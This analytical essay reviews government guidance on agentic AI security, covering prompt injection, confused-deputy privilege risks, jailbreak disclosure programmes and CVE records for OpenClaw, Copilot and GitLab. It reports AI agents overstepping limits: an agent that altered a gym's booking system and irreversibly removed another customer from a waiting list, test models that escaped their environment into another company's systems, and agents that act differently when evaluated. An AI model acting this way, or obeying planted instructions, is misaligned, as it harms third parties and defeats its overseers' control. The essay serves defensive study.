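The agencies' main example of a privilege risk is an organisation that lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers on its own. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the agent's output and trust its actions without checking them.

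An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests. The agent carries them out with its own permissions, changing contracts and approving payments without triggering an alert. Security engineers call it a confused deputy when someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them. The audit log delays detection because every entry names the procurement agent, which had permission for these actions.

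The agencies list their controls in later chapters without matching them to the example. Some of the more elaborate controls would have done little in that case. The agencies recommend that an agent give fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged call, but the agent in the example would have passed this check because it really was the procurement agent. Rechecking permissions at each request also helps little if the permissions are too broad.

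Narrower permissions would have limited the harm without much hindering the agent's work. An agent that writes to suppliers may need to read contracts but hardly needs to alter them. The agencies also suggest separating roles, for example into a "Reader" and an "Actuator", so that the agent exposed to outside tools cannot make payments. The most important control on payments is human approval, which the agencies want before any high-impact action. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. The attacker's payment would then have needed a person's consent, though a busy person might still approve a plausible invoice. A regularly checked list of approved tools might have exposed the compromise earlier, and a record of what each tool supplied would have shortened the investigation.

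However, the organisation wanted an agent that approves purchases by itself, and requiring a human to sign off on each payment removes much of that autonomy. The agencies generally advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and an organisation following that advice would not have given an agent control of payments.

### Planning for unexpected behaviour

The agencies' central advice, given in their conclusion, is that until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and plan for it, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

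An AI agent's behavior is hard to predict. Identical prompts may lead to different actions because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding context changes. Existing evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and only partly reproduce real conditions, and agents may behave differently during an evaluation than they do in use. The agencies conclude that these gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Supervision only partly compensates, since an agent can act faster than people can monitor it. Checking each component separately isn't enough either, because many failures come from how components interact.

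An organisation can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes even if nobody can predict what the agent will do. It can keep a known working version of the system to return to, and require approval before any action that cannot be undone. It can also isolate agents so that a failure in one does not spread, and deny them write access to the logs that investigators would need. The agencies recommend starting with limited access and widening it step by step. They also ask organisations to consider solutions other than an agent, including dropping a low-value process.

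This reasoning holds up well, partly because it applies even to agents that are usually reliable. An agent that handles nearly every invoice correctly can still do serious damage with the one it gets wrong. However, the advice is meant to apply until practices mature, and the agencies do not describe what mature practices would look like, so an organisation cannot tell when it can stop following the advice.

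The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a more usable test in a companion post, which New Business reprinted. Under this test, an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. Few agents would pass if "understand" were taken literally, since the NCSC says in the same post that even AI models without tools are notoriously difficult to interpret. It is easier for an organisation to check whether it can monitor and contain an agent.

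### Prompt injection

The joint guidance treats prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from the language models inside them. Its first example is a phishing email containing instructions that lead a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. The agencies also warn that web search can bring hostile text into the model's input, and that tools can send instructions back to the model. The guidance has no chapter on prompt injection, and at one point it groups prompt injection with jailbreaks as techniques for making agents take unauthorised actions, which hides the difference between the two.

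The agencies' recommended defences include setting a clear hierarchy of instructions, considering how much to trust each data source, filtering for injected text, and checking what tools return. They say only that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks, and do not discuss whether a complete fix is possible.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) later took a firmer position. It said that prompt injection cannot be fixed and urged controls in the "harness", according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. ASD uses "harness" for the layer around one or more models that handles planning, tool use and output checking. It has also published guidance on harnesses, announced in its *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*. If prompt injection cannot be fixed, protection depends mostly on limiting what an agent may do. The joint guidance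 already contains such limits, but it presents them mainly as a response to excessive privileges.

### What the guidance leaves out about reporting flaws

The agencies do not mention CVE numbers or coordinated disclosure in the guidance. They do not tell agent suppliers to publish an address for reports or tell researchers whom to contact about a flaw. Yet CISA and the NSA knew the process well, since they also helped write the 2026 guide to coordinated disclosure.

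The agencies recommend that organisations work with major AI developers and governments to compile information about threats, share evaluation results, and help build common categories of attack. They refer readers to CISA's playbook for collaboration on AI security. They also suggest using monitoring data to respond quickly, for example by patching problems that show up in the system's logs. That works when the operator notices the problem, but it gives no role to an outsider who finds it first.

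This omission is defensible. The guidance is mostly about adopting agents safely, and if agents belong within existing security frameworks, the existing disclosure process presumably applies to them too.

But the agencies' account of how agents fail suggests that the process will not suit every failure. They write that the cascade in their structural example comes "not from a single bug" but from the system's interconnected structure and autonomous behaviour, which makes it hard to state the cause that a CVE record requires. In the accountability example, nobody can work out which component caused the error, so a finder would not know which supplier to contact. And if identical prompts can produce different actions, the supplier may be unable to reproduce what a finder reports. Not all of these failures would count as vulnerabilities, but for those that would, the agencies do not say how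 a finder or supplier should deal with these obstacles.

### Too cautious or too general?

Cybersecurity Dive noted that the advice to keep agents to low-risk work came as businesses were racing to adopt them. The research firm Forrester approved of the caution, but also contrasted it with Silicon Valley's "move fast, break things" culture in *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*.

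The rule arguably excludes much of what makes agents attractive to businesses. Purchasing and customer support, the subjects of two of the agencies' own scenarios, both involve money or private data. The guidance is also somewhat inconsistent. The agencies first note that agents increasingly support mission-critical work, then tell organisations to use them only for low-risk tasks, and later explain how to approve high-stakes actions. They are probably stating a rule and then adding safeguards for organisations that will go beyond it. They ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but let them decide what counts as "low-risk".

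The agencies reply that a single failure can quickly become a serious incident when an agent has too many privileges. They do not oppose agents in principle, and the British post encourages responsible adoption, particularly for repetitive, well-understood tasks. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to an OpenAI test in which models had left their test environment and accessed the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It restated the May advice and encouraged organisations to continue adopting AI. The test is weak evidence about everyday products because OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off, but it supports the assumption that agents may act in ways nobody planned.

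The complaint that the guidance is too general is stronger. The guidance contains over 100 recommended practices but does not rank them, so a small company has no obvious way to choose the ten that matter most. Forrester interprets the agencies' remarks about immature evaluation methods as an admission that "general guidance has inherent limits", but those remarks are about testing agents, not about guidance. Forrester is also promoting its own framework of 39 controls as the remedy. It says that both documents start from the premise that existing security frameworks are inadequate. The agencies do find gaps in current tools and standards, but they tell organisations to build on those frameworks.

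Later British advice was more concrete. On 20 August the NCSC recommended robust sandboxes for higher-risk agents, network connections that are off by default where possible, and a way to halt an agent immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC also warned organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model. This advice is provisional, and DIGIT reported that the NCSC was working with partners on formal guidance to replace it. Effective practices are likely to change as the technology develops, so it makes some sense to keep a document from six agencies general and put the details in notices that one agency can revise quickly.

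### How far the guidance reaches a home user

CISA announced the joint guidance as help for organisations. Unlike Singapore's advisory on OpenClaw, the guidance has no separate list of advice for individuals. The agencies divide their advice among developers, vendors and operators. Someone who installs an open-source agent at home is the operator and also takes on part of the vendor's job, such as choosing safe settings.

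This person cannot carry out much of the operators' chapter, which calls for several independent monitoring systems, regular penetration tests and a central service that checks every request. Even the simpler British questions about who approves an agent's access, who watches it and who can stop it depend on having more than one person available. At home, one person does all three jobs and may be asleep while the agent works.

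Some of the advice also works well for consumers. The agencies recommend phased deployment, and the retiree who wanted OpenClaw to manage mail, a calendar and an electricity bill could start with the calendar and add other access later. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives, and a direct debit can pay the electricity bill without an agent.

In August the Australian agency applied the guidance to individuals after an incident at a gym. A Melbourne resident who works for an AI company had asked an OpenClaw agent to book a popular class, according to CybersecAsia's *First autonomous agentic attack documented in Australia* (2026). The agent made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called the incident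 an example of the unintended behaviour described in the joint guidance. The agency advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority, and review and approve what they do, particularly when other people or outside services are involved.

The first part of that advice would not have prevented the incident, because booking a gym class is a low-risk, non-sensitive task. The danger came from what the agent could do inside someone else's system, and the person harmed was a stranger. Human approval might have worked, but only if the request had shown how the agent planned to get the place, because a user who was asked only "book the 6 a.m. class?" would say yes.

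The notice still clearly improves on the agency's earlier advice to the public. The Australian Signals Directorate (2023) suggested that individuals ask whether an AI system has a good reputation, whether they need to share particular information with it, how it will use that information, and how to make sure its output is accurate. None of these questions covers what a system may do on a person's behalf.

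Most of the other follow-up material is also for organisations. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* explains that the NCSC's August advice is for people who design and operate systems in businesses and public bodies. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations* is likewise for organisations. In November, Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents* drew on the joint guidance to advise small firms without an AI team, almost none of which were using agents yet. In its notice about the gym, the Australian agency promised more AI security guidance for individuals.

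## The UK's position on prompt injection and bypassed safeguards

In a blog post published on 8 December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's NCSC, warned security professionals that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection attacks. The post is signed and uses phrases such as "I'd argue", so it carries less weight than formal guidance. The joint guidance that the NCSC and other agencies issued in May 2026 does not discuss whether prompt injection has a complete fix.

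Three months earlier, the NCSC had written about jailbreaks in a joint text with the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. The two bodies suggested that AI companies could collect reports of ways to bypass a model's safeguards (its training, filters and other defences against misuse), much as software companies collect bug reports.

### Why SQL injection has a reliable fix

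Most programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A library's website might have a box where visitors type an author's name. If the developer was careless, the program pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command and sends it to the database. An attacker can then type something that the database interprets as the end of the name and the start of another command. David C notes that one innocent-looking field can let an attacker extract or change an entire database, or even run code on its server.

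Developers prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the gap. Because the command is already fixed, the database can only look the text up as a name, whatever it says, so the developer doesn't have to guess what attackers will type.

Prompt injection looks like SQL injection. In David C's example, a recruiter's program instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, then adds the CV. One applicant hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview, and the model follows it. The NCSC had once suggested that prompt injection might be the SQL injection of the future, as Malwarebytes recalled a day after David C's post. David C now considers the comparison dangerous because it encourages experienced web developers to expect a fix as complete as the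 one for SQL injection.

### The argument that prompt injection may be permanent

David C's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An injection attack succeeds when a system carries out, as an instruction, something it should have handled only as data.
2. In a database, instructions are things the engine does and data is what it stores or looks up. A developer can therefore enforce the separation whatever the data contains.
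3. A language model has no such separation. The recruiter's instruction and the CV reach it as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and all it does with them is predict the next token.
4. The usual defences are to detect injected text, to train the model to give real instructions priority, and to mark outside text as data. All of them try to add a separation to a technology that doesn't have one.

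It follows, in David C's view, that developers can make attacks rarer and less damaging but may never eliminate them.

The premises about databases are uncontroversial. The premise about language models is true of current models, and at one point the post limits it to them, but it doesn't show that nobody could build a model with a separate channel for instructions. The final step is also weaker than it looks. A human secretary reads the employer's request and a stranger's letter with the same eyes, and very rarely obeys the letter. Perhaps training could make a model about as reliable.

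That would still not be enough for security, because the attacker chooses the text. An agent that obeys one planted instruction in ten thousand would handle ordinary mail very well, but an attacker can try many wordings on their own copy, needs to find only one that works, and can then send it to every other user. David C makes a similar point about filters that block known phrases, noting that an attack can be reworded in endless ways. The argument is a good reason not to rely on the model to resist planted text, but a weaker reason to think that no future model could.

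David C mostly hedges the conclusion, with phrases like "very possible" and "a good chance", but the post also says without qualification that the risk cannot be fully mitigated. The Australian agency later stated, without hedging, that prompt injection cannot be fixed. CyberScoop pointed out that some independent researchers and AI companies had been saying much the same as the NCSC. The companies' agreement lends the conclusion some support because they would profit most from announcing a fix, although the conclusion also gives them an excuse when an attack succeeds.

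### The confused deputy

David C suggests viewing prompt injection as a case of the confused deputy, the problem that affected the procurement agent in the joint guidance. The recruiter's program is a simpler example. An applicant doesn't have permission to add anyone to the interview list, but the program does. By hiding a sentence in the CV, the applicant gets the program to use that permission for them.

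In ordinary software, developers can solve this by making the program check who made the request and use only that person's rights. This is much harder with a language model, because nothing in the word "approve" shows whether it came from the candidate's experience or from the hidden sentence. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable".

Seeing the problem this way also makes it easier to report, because a CVE record could cite an established category, CWE-441 (the confused deputy), which the post links to. David C also describes prompt injection as a vulnerability in applications, because the developer puts trusted instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, then relies on the answer as if there were a firm boundary between them. On that description, someone who finds such a flaw should report it first to the agent's developer, even though the underlying weakness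 is in the model.

### What designers should do instead

The main advice is to assume that an attacker can make the model use any tool connected to it. Designers should consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools, then limit the tools with ordinary, deterministic code. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level, a rule David C borrows from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

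The rule works well for the user with a roofer's advertisement in the morning's mail. The roofer has no right to send messages from the user's account, so the agent shouldn't have that right while it is reading the roofer's mail. Nobody can trace an output to the sentence that caused it, so under this rule the program treats everything the model has just read as if it were malicious.

Other measures make attacks harder without preventing them. David C cites Microsoft research which found that marking outside text as data reduces successful injections, and adds that even simple tags around it can help. Developers should be wary of lists of banned phrases and of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. They should also keep detailed logs, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs. An attacker usually needs several attempts to get the wording right, so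 a run of failed tool requests may be an early sign of an attack. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

Nearly all of this is work for the supplier, a welcome change from the advice on OpenClaw, which left users to create restricted accounts and inspect the code in skills. Only the developer can make an agent lose its permission to send messages whenever it opens a stranger's email, although users can refuse to connect a bank account.

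### Closing particular routes

One could reply to David C that developers can fix the agent without fixing the model. If the surrounding program separates trusted from untrusted input, it can block specific routes from a planted sentence to a harmful action. The post cites two 2025 papers on protection by design, one by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH and the other by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. Some researchers worked on both.

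If the user asks only for a summary of the mail, the program can decide on every step before it opens a message: fetch the mail, give it to a model that has no tools, and show the result as plain text. If the developers have written this correctly, nothing in the roofer's message can make the agent forward the other eleven messages, because none of these steps sends mail. This guarantee is as firm as the one a parameterised query gives, but it doesn't stop the message from influencing the summary, so the roofer may still appear at the top of the list.

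Protecting an agent is harder when the right action depends on what the messages contain. If the user says "accept the cheapest roofing quote", the program can limit the agent to replying to people who sent a quote, and can ask the user to confirm. But a sentence planted in one of the messages could still skew the model's comparison of the quotes. If the user says "do whatever my landlord asks in today's email", the agent is supposed to treat the landlord's text as instructions, so strictly separating instructions from data would prevent it from doing the job. Requests like these are a large part of an agent's appeal, so developers will often be tempted to weaken the separation.

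The reply is therefore right about individual routes, and David C recommends closing them. This matters because a supplier might cite the slogan "prompt injection cannot be fixed" to dismiss a report that a planted email makes an agent forward someone's mailbox. The model may well always tend to follow planted text, but the supplier can still use an ordinary software update to remove the agent's permission to send mail while it reads strangers' messages.

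The controls around an agent can fail too. In interim advice issued in August 2026, after several incidents in which models had acted without authorisation, the NCSC cautioned that agents may find weaknesses in the controls meant to contain them, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The NCSC also asked organisations to count every key, token and logged-in session an agent can reach when estimating the damage it could do. AISI saw a mild example of controls failing in April, when it ran OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research, through leaks that developers can fix once they find them.

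Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but by David C's account attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of data leaks before better defaults and methods made the problem rare. David C fears that developers now adding language models to most applications will repeat the pattern, this time without a complete fix.

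### Borrowing disclosure practice for jailbreaks

The joint proposal on safeguards, AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, appeared on 2 September 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, it was written by Kate S, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, and Robert Kirk, a research scientist at AISI. It considers two kinds of programme, which Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* lists as Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes. The bounty programmes pay for reports. The proposal's suggestions draw on the NCSC's research and on AISI's experience of testing safeguards and helping to judge a public contest in which participants attacked AI agents.

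The British paper said that the bounty programmes OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched could be useful. Outside testers can help keep safeguards effective after a model's release. The paper also expressed hope that such programmes would encourage responsible disclosure, bring more of the security community into AI work and give researchers a place to practise.

Much of the process for disclosing software vulnerabilities can be applied to AI with little change. The NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2* recommends a disclosure policy similar to the one in CISA's guide, with a contact route and a clear scope. It also recommends giving each report an automatic reference number. An AI company could adopt all of this, but *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors provided no channel for reports, and only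 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

A promise not to take legal action also carries over to safeguard testing, but it has to cover more. FCDO Services, a British public body, promises in its *Vulnerability reporting* policy not to seek prosecution of researchers who report a flaw in good faith and follow its rules. Someone who tests a safeguard has to ask the model for material that the company forbids, which may breach the terms of service from the first attempt. The company could close the tester's account without going to court, so a useful promise would have to rule that out as well. Researchers had asked for such protection before the British proposal. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented a paper by 34 authors that included legal wording for developers to adopt, a standard report form and a design for bounties.

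Rewards are easy to copy in principle, but the British paper leaves open what incentives participants would need. A company also has to decide what it is paying for. Anyone can confirm a missing login check by seeing whether the page opens, but for a bypassed safeguard, someone has to judge whether the model's answer was harmful or just looked alarming.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

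Software companies usually publish a flaw once they have a fix, but it isn't clear what counts as a fix for a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually implement a fix after they learn of a particular jailbreak, but that researchers keep finding new ones. Unlike a missing login check, which a company can add to a page permanently, a jailbreak may have related methods that still work after the company blocks the reported one.

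Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, divides its findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a problem is a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, it could soon lead to concrete harm by giving malicious users real help, and a specific and feasible technical fix exists. This category covers conventional security flaws and a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as jailbreaks that work for almost any request. Transluce tells the developer about security vulnerabilities before it publishes. It classes most other problems with models' behaviour and safeguards as behavioural flaws.

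This is a sensible way to avoid flooding companies with secret reports about every bad answer. But the requirement for a feasible fix fits poorly with the CVE rules, which allow a flaw to get a number even if nobody knows how to fix it. Developers may most need early warning of severe weaknesses that have no known fix.

Severity is also difficult to judge. The British paper lists, among its open questions, how to rate a bypass without knowing where the model is in use. A forbidden answer in a chat window may add little to what a search engine would find, but the same failure could be far more serious in an agent that can run programs. The person who reports the bypass may not know which products contain the model.

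The British authors also asked how companies could work together on attacks that transfer from one model to another. If a jailbreak also works on three competitors' models, publishing it after only one company has fixed it exposes the others. Yet Longpre and Appel found that researchers often tell only one developer, and many don't report at all. They proposed a central body to pass reports to every company affected, a purpose the later FLARE-AI reporting form also serves. The British authors left open how public the programmes should be.

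### Conditions for a useful programme

Kate S and Kirk did not advise every AI company to open a programme at once. A developer should first have mature security management and a working process for responsible disclosure, because otherwise it may mishandle the reports it receives. Sorting and managing them can also be expensive. Infosecurity Magazine summarised three further principles:

- The scope should be clear enough for participants to know what would count as success.
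- The developer should complete its own review, and deal with the weaknesses it finds, before it invites outsiders.
- Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing them.

Being able to reproduce a problem matters more here than with most software bugs because a model's answers vary so much. A developer with only a screenshot may not be able to tell whether its fix worked or the problem just didn't recur on the next try. The required internal review saves money as well as protecting the model, since a company that skips it will pay outsiders to report problems its own staff could have found quickly.

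The same source also stressed that having a bypass programme does not in itself make a model safer, and later evidence supports this. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that safeguards were improving but that testers could still bypass those of every system they examined, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Two months later, AISI announced an automated technique that produced widely applicable jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. These results are only indirect evidence about prompt injection, because they concern users who misuse a model rather than text planted in an agent's mail. They do suggest that a bypass programme will keep receiving reports indefinitely, and that a company should budget for it as a permanent cost.

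Nearly a year after the proposal, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still thought researchers lacked a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. In October 2026 the UK government announced plans to change legislation and introduce new incident response to deal with AI security threats (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). A change in the law could help testers in a way company policies cannot, because a company can only promise not to take action itself.

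Reporting a prompt injection in a consumer agent is slightly different from reporting a bypassed safeguard. The September proposal is about safeguards, and David C's post advises designers but does not discuss how an outsider should report a flaw. A bypass programme that pays for forbidden answers might reject a report that a planted email makes an agent forward private messages, since the agent is allowed to forward mail. The finder would probably do better to contact the supplier's ordinary security team and explain that a stranger can read the user's mail.

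## Agent flaws that received CVE numbers

Some suppliers already treat a planted instruction that exposes private data as an ordinary vulnerability. Microsoft has published a CVE record for one such flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. GitLab has published another for its platform, which developers use to store code and track tasks. Neither product is strictly a consumer agent, but the records show how the CVE system handles prompt injection. OpenClaw has hundreds of CVE records, but most seem to concern more conventional mistakes.

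The table lists three OpenClaw records alongside the other two. The 6.9 score uses CVSS version 4 and the rest use version 3.1, so it is not strictly comparable with them.

| CVE ID | Product | Assigned by | Score | Affected versions | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25253 | OpenClaw | MITRE | 8.8 | Before 2026.1.29 | Update, and replace any token that may have leaked |
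| CVE-2026-25474 | OpenClaw | GitHub | 7.5 | Before 2026.2.1 | Update, or set a secret and restrict network access |
| CVE-2026-27004 | OpenClaw | GitHub | 6.9 | Before 2026.2.15 | Update |
| CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft | 9.3 | None given | Nothing |
| CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab EE | GitLab | 6.4 | 16.0 up to 17.6.5, 17.7 up to 17.7.4, 17.8 up to 17.8.2 (end points not affected) | Update |

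### The first OpenClaw flaw and its two finders

Belgium's warning of 2 February was about CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in OpenClaw's control page. The page opens in the user's browser and connects to the gateway, the part of the program that relays commands to the agent. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the page accepted a gateway address from a link and connected to it without asking the user, sending the user's access token to that address. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a copy of the project's own advisory in a database of open-source flaws, attributes the flaw to the automatic connection and the lack of a check on the address. An attacker who obtained the token could change the agent's settings and run code on the user's computer.

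Since OpenClaw version 2026.1.29, the user has to confirm a new gateway address before the page connects to it. Updating does not cancel a token that an attacker already has, so the security company depthfirst also told users to replace any token they suspected had leaked (*1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys*, 2026).

Two security companies, depthfirst and Ethiack, found the flaw, apparently independently, but sources differ on whom they credit. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* credits depthfirst alone, while Branquinho (2026), in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours*, presents it as Ethiack's discovery. Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026) credits both Mav Levin of depthfirst and André Baptista of Ethiack. Neither the CVE record nor the project's advisory names a finder, but the record links to both companies'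 posts, and depthfirst's post acknowledges that somebody else reported the same bug. Ethiack reported it on 26 January, and the fix entered the main copy of the code two days later. It is unclear which company was first because depthfirst gives no date for its report.

Both companies used automated tools and seem to have found the flaw within days of each other. This supports the agencies' warning against long embargoes.

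The flaw was already public when it received a CVE number. Ethiack's post is dated 29 January, and The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) dates the fixed release to 30 January. MITRE reserved the number and published the record within the same second on 1 February, so the number played no part in private disclosure and only gave the flaw a common name. The record shows that the request came through MITRE's online form, but not who sent it.

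### An unchecked secret and an over-wide view

GitHub, which hosts OpenClaw's code and is also a CNA, assigned the CVE numbers for the project's other two flaws.

CVE-2026-25474 concerns a webhook, an address to which an outside service sends new messages as they arrive. People who control OpenClaw through Telegram can set one up, along with a secret that Telegram includes in each delivery to prove where it came from. If the user had set no secret, OpenClaw accepted deliveries without checking them, according to MITRE's *OpenClaw has a Telegram webhook request forgery* (2026). Anyone who could reach the address could then forge a message that seemed to come from the owner. The flaw affected only people who had turned on webhook mode, which is off by default.

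The program presented a stranger's forged message to the model as the owner's, so even a model that never obeyed strangers would have acted on it. The flaw resembles prompt injection because a stranger gives the agent orders, but the fault was in the program rather than the model. Its official category is insufficient verification of data authenticity, which makes it closely related to the missing login check.

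The project fixed the flaw by making OpenClaw refuse to start webhook mode without a secret. GCVE's *GHSA-MP5H-M6QJ-6292* (2026), a copy of the advisory, adds that by default the webhook now accepts connections only from the same computer. Users who could not update immediately could set a strong secret and limit who could reach the address. Unlike the first advisory, this one also credits the person who reported the flaw.

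GitHub's CVSS assessment rated the flaw's effect on integrity as high and its effects on confidentiality and availability as none. Yet a forged order to an agent that can read files might well expose them. According to the record, the consequences depend on which commands and tools the user has enabled. Agent flaws in general are hard to score because a single number cannot reflect those differences. Here, the same 7.5 applies to an agent that only keeps a shopping list and to one with full access to a mailbox.

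A later OSV record, *CVE-2026-28454*, also describes OpenClaw failing to check the secret in Telegram webhook mode, but the security firm VulnCheck assigned this number. The record lists 2026.2.2 rather than 2026.2.1 as the first safe version. The two records may be duplicates, or the first fix may have been incomplete.

CVE-2026-27004 concerns OpenClaw, which keeps conversations in separate sessions and gives its agent tools to list sessions, read their history and send messages to them. MITRE's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026) explains that when several people shared an agent, these tools could reach more sessions than some operators intended. For example, one flatmate might have been able to read another's conversation. The fix adds a setting with four levels of visibility and makes a fairly narrow one the default. OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65*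 (2026) rates the practical risk as generally low for the typical user, who runs a single agent or shares it only with people they trust.

This is the least clear-cut of the three. According to the record, it is primarily a configuration issue, and whether it violated a security policy depends on what each operator intended. The CVE rules do allow numbers for insecure defaults, so the assignment seems reasonable. The record also includes a second problem, in which OpenClaw could overlook a webhook secret the user had set for one account. Under the rules, flaws that developers can fix independently should have separate numbers, but perhaps GitHub did not regard the second problem as a vulnerability in itself.

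### Over 600 numbers for one agent

By 18 November 2026, stack.watch's *Openclaw Openclaw*, a count based on NVD data, listed 638 vulnerabilities for the year, with an average score of 6.8. It listed 608 of them under the agent itself. The project's own advisories accumulated faster, reaching 602 by 15 May, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026). An advisory can exist without a CVE number, so the two totals measure different things.

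*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts 470 advisories, published up to 15 April, by the part of the system they affect. Only 11 of them, or 2.3%, concern the "agent context window", the text the model takes in. The gateway's connection interface accounts for 121, including seven critical ones. Another 39 concern the container meant to isolate the agent. OpenClaw relied on the user's own container software to enforce that isolation.

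The figures cover only what people report and publish, which is probably a poor guide to what attackers could use, so they don't show that prompt injection is a small part of OpenClaw's risk. A missing check fits easily into an advisory because it has a location in the code, an affected version and a fix. An agent's general tendency to follow planted instructions has none of these, and somebody who notices it may never file a report.

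Some of the ordinary errors also undermine precautions that agencies recommend, such as human approval. In CVE-2026-100598, a user's reaction to an unrelated message in the chat app Signal, such as a thumbs-up, could count as approval of a pending action, such as running a command. The error was not in the model, and version 2026.7.1 fixed it.

### EchoLeak, a number for a hosted service

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. An attacker could plant instructions that made Copilot retrieve private data and send it out of the system. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June, according to Willison (2025). Willison regards EchoLeak as one of a long series of similar flaws, which arise when a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

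Microsoft is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) and assigned the Copilot flaw its number, CVE-2025-32711. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) contains little detail. Its one-sentence description is that "AI command injection" lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The affected-version field contains a dash because Copilot runs on Microsoft's computers and customers have no version to check. Microsoft tagged the record as concerning an exclusively hosted service. The record does not describe what the company changed.

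The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that customers did not have to do anything and that there was no evidence of malicious use. A CVE record normally helps people find out whether they need to update, but this one cannot. It does give customers a name for the flaw that they can use when asking Microsoft whether their data was exposed. It also shows that a major supplier regards a prompt injection as a critical vulnerability. The record is useful because users would probably never hear of the flaw otherwise, but they still have to trust that Microsoft has fixed it.

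Microsoft rates the severity of the Copilot flaw at 9.3, while the NVD rates it at 7.5. Both assume that the attacker needs no account and that the victim does not have to do anything. Microsoft's score is higher because it also judged that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker can alter some data as well as read it. Whether the damage spreads beyond the component is hard to judge for an assistant designed to access mail, documents and chats, because it is not obvious whether the user's mailbox counts as part of Copilot.

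### GitLab's record and the category for prompt injection

GitLab's CVE-2024-3303 is a much more conventional record. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, which is an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page maintained by Luxembourg's computer emergency team, reproduces the record in full. The record lists three ranges of affected versions and the versions to upgrade to (17.6.5, 17.7.4, 17.8.2 or later), and credits an outside researcher who reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty programme. An administrator who runs GitLab on a company server can quickly check the version number to see whether an upgrade is needed.

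The score is lower because the attack is harder. GitLab judged that the attacker needed an account, that a user had to take some action, and that success depended on conditions outside the attacker's control. The technical details are in two linked reports that outsiders need permission to read, so readers without access can tell from the record that an upgrade fixed the flaw, but not how.

GitLab filed the flaw under CWE-1427, a category for prompt injection. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model fail to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions. According to CIRCL's history of the category, Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, two months after GitLab reserved the flaw's CVE number.

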